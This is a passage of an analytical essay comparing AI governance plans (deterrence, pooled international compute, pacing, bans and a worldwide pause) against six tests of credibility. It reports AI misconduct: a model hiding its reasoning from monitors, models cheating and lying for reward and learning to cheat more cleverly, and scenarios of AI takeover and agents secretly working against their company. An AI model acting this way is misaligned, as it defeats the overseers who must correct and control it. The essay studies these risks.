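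A state that feared sabotage would also have good reason to disperse its data centres, put them underground and hand them to the army, which would make detection harder and weaken civilian oversight. The deterrence proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* depends on governments deliberately leaving their projects vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1972, when they agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles, but they did it by treaty, and the United States withdrew thirty years later. Stable deterrence may therefore need much of the negotiation it was meant to replace.

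Even if deterrence worked, governments could still race right up to the threshold and use the AI they already had to automate factories and armies as fast as possible. Small countries could make no threats of their own and would have to hope that the large ones judged correctly.

### Controlling the most powerful AI together

One extension of MAIM tries to fix these faults by combining deterrence with shared development. Member states would put most of the world's frontier computing power into a few secure facilities under a new international organisation, which would develop AI there up to limits that the members adjusted over time. Both the organisation and individual states could halt dangerous work. Its decisions would be modelled on those of the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, which put the main materials of war in France, West Germany and four other countries under a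 common authority, partly so that none of them could secretly prepare to fight the others.

This would help with all three objections. A large cluster outside the shared facilities would be suspicious whatever it was computing, so inspectors would have less to interpret. The members would agree on the limits instead of guessing each other's thresholds. They could respond to a violation first by cutting off access to chips and models, well before anyone considered force.

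It would also create new problems. If every member could stop the work, any member could demand concessions from the others by threatening to do so. If only the organisation could stop it, whoever controlled the organisation might control the world. Carlsmith's fear that a merged project would concentrate power applies here more than to any other proposal. Letting both the organisation and the states halt dangerous work is meant to guard against this, but it helps only if somebody notices the work and wants to stop it. A majority of members could still use the shared AI against a minority, or against their own citizens.

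Governments considered a similar arrangement in 1946, when the United States proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was running. China would have the same complaint if it had to hand over its chips while American companies still had the best models. The AI Futures Project's plan addresses this complaint by letting China catch up first.

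Countries without frontier AI companies could begin without the United States and China. Britain and European Union members such as France could form a coalition open to any country and announce early which AI projects they would regard as threats. This might influence opinion in Washington and Beijing, but the coalition could do little more at first. Its members own a small share of the world's advanced chips, so even if they pooled them, nearly all frontier AI would remain outside the arrangement.

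## What would an alternative have to show to be credible?

Opponents of a pause ask how anyone would get China to agree, how inspectors would find hidden chips and how the pause would end. Those are good questions, and they apply equally to any alternative. The six tests below come from objections that people in this debate have made to one another's plans. Every plan, including a pause, should face all of them.

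| Objection | Who raised it, and against what | Test for every plan |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down only delays superintelligence | Miotti, against pacing | Is there a stopping point short of superintelligence? |
| People may not notice when AI is about to become dangerous | Scott Alexander, against a surgical pause | Can people recognise that point in time? |
| The Chinese won't pause | Bessent, against a pause | Does the plan bind every capable developer, rivals included? |
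| Four more countries got the bomb despite a treaty | Free Beacon, against a pause | Can the plan survive one serious failure? |
| Researchers might learn little while they wait | Belrose and Hanson, against a pause | What happens if nobody solves alignment? |
| Enforcement would concentrate power | Carlsmith, about a pause | Who decides afterwards? |

Most of these objections were aimed at some kind of pause, so the list shouldn't favour a pause. In MIRI's *Summary* of a 2025 paper, its researchers instead compare four courses by the disasters each might allow: loss of control, misuse, war and permanent authoritarian rule. They reject an American government race to superintelligence, light regulation, and threats of sabotage, which leaves a global halt. The comparison mostly covers what would happen after the world had chosen a course. This favours a halt, because its biggest weakness is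 the difficulty of getting the world to choose it.

### Is there a stopping point?

A usable stopping point needs something to measure, a level at which work stops, and somebody with the power to stop it. People at AI companies have given dates for major steps. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's chief scientist was aiming for a fully autonomous AI researcher by 2028. A co-founder of Anthropic expected a decision between 2027 and 2030 on whether to let AI improve itself recursively, and called that step "the ultimate risk". But a date for a decision isn't a stopping point unless somebody says beforehand which results would rule out going ahead.

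Dangerous skills are hard to separate from useful ones. Irving, chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute until this year, thinks a superintelligence would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). He says companies deliberately train for skills very close to these. A company that stopped improving its models' planning would have to stop improving most of its products.

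No customer wants a model that can hide its reasoning from monitors, so a rule that stopped development when a model could do this would hurt business less than rules triggered by other capabilities. Such a rule might already have stopped OpenAI, because GPT-6 Astra hid its reasoning in some tests.

### Can anyone recognise the point in time?

Irving argues in his October essay that people can't expect to settle the most important disputes about AI risk until it is too late to change course. He uses his estimate of a 50% chance of extinction, which he doesn't claim is precise, to show how much is still unsettled. He concludes that governments should pause AI development now despite the uncertainty.

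Geoffrey Irving gave his reasons in more detail in June, in an interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Today's models are still worse than people in important ways, so all the evidence about alignment methods comes from systems that people can more or less supervise. According to the interview notes, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, people can usually tell whether such a model's work is good and correct its mistakes. Once models surpass people, they would increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors, and experiments on weaker models can't show whether good behaviour survives that change.

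Irving's example is Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. The team had trained it fairly successfully not to say racist things when it answered factual questions. When they then trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. The good behaviour hadn't carried over to a new kind of task. Sparrow was one small, old model, and Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but he doesn't want to rely entirely on that.

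If he is right, waiting for proof of danger means acting too late, which is a problem for liability law and for Zuckerberg's promise to adjust if harmful examples emerge. But a pause would also be hard to end, because nobody could learn in advance that a superintelligence is safe to build. Irving's new nonprofit, Resolution, hopes to address this problem with mathematics and small experiments that imitate a model smarter than its supervisor. It doesn't expect a complete proof of safety. Showing that one family of methods fails and another doesn't would still be useful, although a result about a simplified model may not hold for a real one.

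The other problem is noticing what has already happened. Despite its monitoring, OpenAI learned of July's break-in only from Hugging Face, according to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. Outsiders see even less. Axios reported that a Stanford index of how open developers are about their models fell from 58 to 40. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants the government to require companies to report how much of their AI development they have automated. These reports would at least give regulators a number to track, and requiring them would not take an agreement with China.

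### Does a safety case prove that anyone understands the model?

Many plans rely on safety cases, though Westover thinks nobody knows how to make one for a dangerous model. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a safety case can now read well without anyone understanding the system, because companies work under time pressure and AI can write the documents. Engineers used to be able to take a good safety case as evidence that its writers understood the system.

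Under Barrett and colleagues' proposal, an auditor could check a developer's understanding. The developer would first write down why its argument is good enough. It would then have to show that the argument is consistent, rests on facts, uses only simplifications that are "true enough" for the decision, and either agrees with outside knowledge or explains why it doesn't.

The person making the decision would then write a personal statement about the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be making. For each of these, they would have to show that they can explain it, reason about it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

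The team tried this on two cases. One was a fictional robot maker deciding whether to let an AI agent, which might be secretly working against the company, write code for robots that work beside people. The method changed the design as well as the paperwork. To support the claim that staff would shut down a misbehaving agent, the team had to consider how long a response would take, how much more capable the AI might become in the meantime, and what to do about code in robots the company had already sold.

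The other case was the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that building superintelligence will kill everyone. Nobody can measure a superintelligence, so the evidence has to be theoretical. Barrett and colleagues still found the method usable, and noted that being unable to understand a very advanced AI "may itself be a useful thing to understand".

That remark suggests a stopping rule: if the person in charge can't explain and predict a system well enough, the company doesn't go ahead. This rule needs no agreed definition of superintelligence and no test that a model might cheat. It would also be strict, because Pachocki says OpenAI is losing some of its ability to read its models' reasoning. But there is little evidence for the method. The team played the roles themselves, and they designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but didn't give them to anyone. A confident executive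 might also pass an oral exam on a model that nobody understands.

### The parity argument

If a worldwide pause is impossible because rivals won't agree to it or because nobody can check that they are keeping it, then any other plan that relies on rivals holding back is impossible for the same reason. By this parity argument, critics who reject a pause on these grounds must also reject the third step of Amodei's plan, Plan A, and a worldwide ban on superintelligence. The argument doesn't show that a pause could work.

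In some respects, a slowdown asks no less of rivals than a pause does. A one-year pause and two years at half speed would each put an honest country a year behind where it would have been, and each would let a cheat who carries on at full speed gain a year's lead. In the slowdown, the cheat needs two years to gain that lead, so others have twice as long to detect the cheating, but a slowdown is harder to inspect than a stop.

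Pacing is easier than a pause mainly when it aims for less delay. Governments would find a two-month slowdown easier to accept than a ten-year halt, but the same is true of a two-month pause. A fair comparison has to be between plans that would delay AI development by the same amount.

Some alternatives don't need other countries to agree, but each has drawbacks. Governments can build defences against pathogens and cyberattacks on their own, and Irving thinks they should, but that doesn't stop anybody from building superintelligence. A country that is ahead can also slow down on its own, but *Stop AI now*, which advocates a pause, concedes that such a pause "expires" once rivals catch up. That would take a few months, or a few years with luck. Deterrence needs no agreement either, but it may require better intelligence than anyone has, and it could start a war.

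The last alternative is to win the race. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said in September, "You can't do safety from second place", a line discussed in Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* The leader does get to study the most capable models first. But a company that has to stay first can't go much slower than its closest rival. MIRI adds that if the winning country's AI had goals of its own, the AI would end up with the power instead of the country.

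Irving doubts that getting rivals to agree is as hard as it sounds. He told Reed that fewer than ten people, mostly the heads of AI companies and a few political leaders, could substantially slow frontier development if they agreed to. The critics' picture of an unstoppable race tends to obscure how few people would have to agree, but any one of them could also wreck the deal. Irving says the companies' leaders don't want to hear this argument and will consider only measures that bind the others too. Joe Benton, who resigned from an Anthropic safety team in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies can't escape the race, according to Geek News Central's *They're Building Skynet!! #1879* (2026).

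Jeremie and Edouard Harris think leaders will agree to a pause only after a disaster. Their company, Gladstone AI, wrote the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk that the American government commissioned. They told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that a treaty is a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. They imagine an AI incident that cuts off power to 93 million people for a month and kills two million, after which Trump negotiates directly with Xi Jinping. They also say the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown isn't ready, and they want the United States to prepare enforcement tools now.

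Their objection applies more to the treaty than to the deal, because the treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate and presidents often make agreements with other countries without that vote. But their forecast depends on a disaster that nobody can plan on, one big enough to frighten two governments and small enough to leave them able to respond.

### Can the plan survive one serious failure?

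Some researchers think the world can survive several failures to align AI. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes their case as of March. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough, argued that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He doesn't expect any single model to gain a decisive advantage, because new models need a great deal of capital, improve slowly during training and have progressed smoothly from one to the next. Jan Leike of Anthropic also thinks companies can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. David Dalrymple, who runs a research programme for a British government agency, had cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

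Whether developers can learn alignment from failures depends on how often those failures are irreversible. Suppose they will learn from ten serious failures before they get alignment right. If each has a 1% chance of being irreversible, the chance of getting through all ten is about 90%. At 5%, it is about 60%. These numbers are invented, and the real chance of a failure being irreversible would probably rise as models became more capable, since a stronger model can do more before anyone stops it.

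In the break-ins since March, four organisations (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute) had serious incidents, and all of them recovered. Their recovery is weak evidence that failures are safe, because even if one such incident in ten were fatal, four in a row would end harmlessly about two times out of three.

How the incidents unfolded may be more informative than how they ended. In lectures last month, Paul Christiano argued that the attack on Hugging Face went through almost the same stages as an attempted takeover would (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). It mainly lacked an AI that saw people as obstacles and wanted to take full control. Christiano helped invent the technique of training models on human ratings, formerly headed safety at the American government's AI testing agency, and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's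 board. He thinks an out-of-control group of AIs could try to overthrow a government as early as next year, and that developing AI as fast as possible would carry about a 50% chance of a takeover. Like Irving's, these estimates are personal judgments.

Irving points out that a company can try again after a failed capabilities experiment, which leaves it with a weak model, but there may be no second attempt after a bad enough alignment failure. Garriga-Alonso's plan depends on every early failure being recoverable, or close to it.

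Rules can fail, just as AI models can. A limit on training compute could still work despite minor cheating, but not if the United States or China withdrew. Deterrence is more fragile because a single mistake could be decisive, whether spies miss a project or a state attacks a harmless one.

### What if nobody solves alignment?

Irving told Reed that the leading companies all plan some mix of training a model to have a good character, using models to help supervise other models, and monitoring everything closely. He thinks this could work, but nobody has a strong argument that it will. He and Amodei disagreed about it in 2018 or 2019, when they both worked at OpenAI and sketched the question on a blackboard. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to generalise to more good behaviour as it grew. Neither has persuaded the other since, which fits Irving's view that the dispute won't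 be settled before it matters.

The third part of the plan also shows signs of trouble. Christiano says that models trained to get high scores increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that when developers penalise the cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. He doesn't think any of the available fixes is reliable yet.

Researchers might also find a safe training method that is slow. Irving mentions safer methods that might be 2 to 10 times slower. If developers get six times more efficient every year, a company whose training was twice as slow would fall about five months behind, and one whose training was ten times slower would fall about 15 months behind. The lead over China, at six or seven months, would cover the first delay but not the second. So a plan that relies on competition might fail even after researchers had solved alignment, because companies could not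 use the solution without falling too far behind. Irving thinks a temporary pause would let them use it.

A credible plan therefore needs to set out what happens if a deadline arrives and no method is good enough. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people can't build AI safely, but he hasn't named the evidence that would convince it. If a halt isn't yet politically possible, MIRI wants to build an "off switch" first, meaning the laws, inspectors and chip records that would let governments shut down dangerous projects. Carlsmith, who is far less certain than MIRI that AI will kill everyone, also supports "building the brakes". Christiano wants developers to slow down now, until they have security and governance good enough to stop later, when stopping matters more.

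People with very different estimates of the risk recommend nearly the same preparation. Brakes are useful if alignment turns out to be hard and have relatively small downsides if it turns out to be easy. The American part of that preparation doesn't depend on China, so the parity argument doesn't apply to it. The argument does apply to the international part, because a brake that only one country can use won't stop the others.

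### Who decides afterwards?

A plan can end with superintelligence under human control, with superintelligence in charge, or without superintelligence. Wang warned against the second outcome, which he called a "handover". Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* cites a 25 November Axios report that some Anthropic employees close to Amodei think people will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it.

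Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wants this. In the post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces, he compares rule by AI to autocracy, which philosophers have claimed for thousands of years makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Even if that were true, he writes, people shouldn't give up legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency, and the same goes for AI. He distinguishes rule by AI from letting AI finish a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favours.

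His critics can point to some earlier remarks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reports that in February he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases, and that in late 2024 he predicted AI systems would be leaders giving orders to humans. The first remark could easily be about tasks like driving, and the second was a forecast, so neither is good evidence that he wants AI to govern.

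Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi and often criticises Anthropic, also found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. The closest he found to contrary evidence was a slide from a 2023 presentation of Anthropic's safety policy, and he doubts the company had fully approved it. Rivals have their own reasons to make the accusation. In June, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that Anthropic's written principles for Claude might give the model a mandate to decide who should have power, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*.

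Mowshowitz makes a broader charge, which Amodei's denial doesn't answer. He thinks most company leaders know that people don't want a handover but have no better plan themselves, so they talk vaguely about democracy and hope that wiser AIs will help them work something out. He calls this "The Plan is No Plan", and the only better course he sees is not to build superintelligence.

Jan Leike of Anthropic rejects the claim that there is a silent consensus for handing control to AI, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI has sketched how people might stay in charge. In Barak's plan, aligned AIs would watch the others and stay ahead of them, so that no misaligned AI became capable enough to endanger the world. But he thinks the current path leads to a quick loss of control, and his plan needs a cap on the speed of progress that he doesn't know how to set. So even this alternative depends on limiting the speed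 of progress, and eventually on rivals keeping to the same cap.

Amodei wrote in the same post that Claude probably couldn't safely build successive frontier models without real human oversight. He didn't say how much oversight would be enough. When Anthropic filed to go public, it reported that each new Claude model helps it build the next one faster. In September, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's new code. A company could hand over development to its models through many small delegations like these, without anyone deciding to do so.

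To pass this test, a plan therefore needs more than good intentions. It should name a body that can refuse the next step, give that body the information to judge, and make sure it could still enforce a refusal. Amodei argues that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI and that no single decision-maker should settle every case. This principle is reasonable, but it doesn't yet specify which body could refuse the next step.

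Plans that stop short of superintelligence have to specify who may lift the limit. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little danger of stopping for an extremely long time, because people won't forget a technology that could be so valuable. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to be put out for fear of never getting warm again. The wish to restart would no doubt survive, but it is less clear that it would prevail against a single country's veto.

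### Five plans, the same tests

The table applies the tests to a specific version of each plan: Amodei's pacing, the White House Accord together with Meta's promises, the British and American bills, the deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and the treaty by Scher and colleagues. The last row adds a test for the objection that nobody has the political will.

| Test | Pacing | Company safeguards | Ban on superintelligence | Deterrence | Worldwide pause |
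|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a stopping point? | Not yet. The waiting period runs out, and nobody has set the checkpoints. | No. The accord has no level at which training must stop. | Yes. The precursors come first, though their wording is vague. | Partly. Each government picks its own threshold and may keep it secret. | Yes. Training stops at 10^24 operations. |
| Can people recognise it in time? | Partly. Evaluators work inside the companies, but tests of alignment are poor. | Doubtful. OpenAI's staff let a test continue despite warnings. | Partly. Some precursors are easy to see, but models can hide skills. | Doubtful. Satellites can't show what a data centre is computing. | At first. Inspectors can count operations, but each one achieves more every year. |
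| Does it bind rivals? | Only at home. China would have to agree separately. | No. Each company decides for itself, and no Chinese company signed. | Only at home. A worldwide ban needs China too. | Yes, without consent, if spies find the project. | Only if the United States and China both join and stay. |
| Can it survive one serious failure? | Partly. Outsiders may catch a fault, but training goes on. | Only a small one. Courts and customers act after the harm. | Partly. The ban leaves a margin, but one foreign project could cross it. | No. A missed project or a mistaken strike could be fatal. | Partly. A small cheat needs time, but a great power's exit would end it. |
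| What if nobody solves alignment? | No answer yet. Development continues, only later. | No answer. Each company judges its own risk. | The ban stays until lawmakers repeal it. | The threats continue as long as governments keep them up. | The halt continues, but it gets harder to enforce. |
| Who decides afterwards? | Unclear. Amodei wants democratic control but names no final body. | Company directors, under little outside control. | National legislatures, each for its own country. | Whichever governments can make the strongest threats. | A council in which the United States and China each have a veto. |
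| Is it in force? | Partly. Anthropic has evaluators and a 14-day wait. | Mostly, but the accord isn't law. | No. Both are still bills. | Its supporters think so, but nobody has tested it. | No. No government has adopted it. |

The plans that do best in the first six rows do worst in the last one. A worldwide pause has the clearest answers because its designers could write a complete treaty without getting anyone to sign it. Companies have adopted safeguards largely because these require so little of them. Adding up the verdicts would therefore be misleading, and the tests don't matter equally to everyone. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% might care most about who ends up with power, while someone who puts it at 50% will look first for a stopping point.

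The table also shows what each side could fix. Supporters of a pause could propose a way to end it that doesn't depend on two vetoes, and find out whether any government would take even the first step of their treaty. Amodei could make his waiting period a real stopping point by requiring it to last until the people in charge can show that they understand the model. That would greatly improve his answers to the first and fifth tests, but development might then stop for years. If rivals had to accept the same rule, he would also have to explain why his objections to a pause didn't apply to it.
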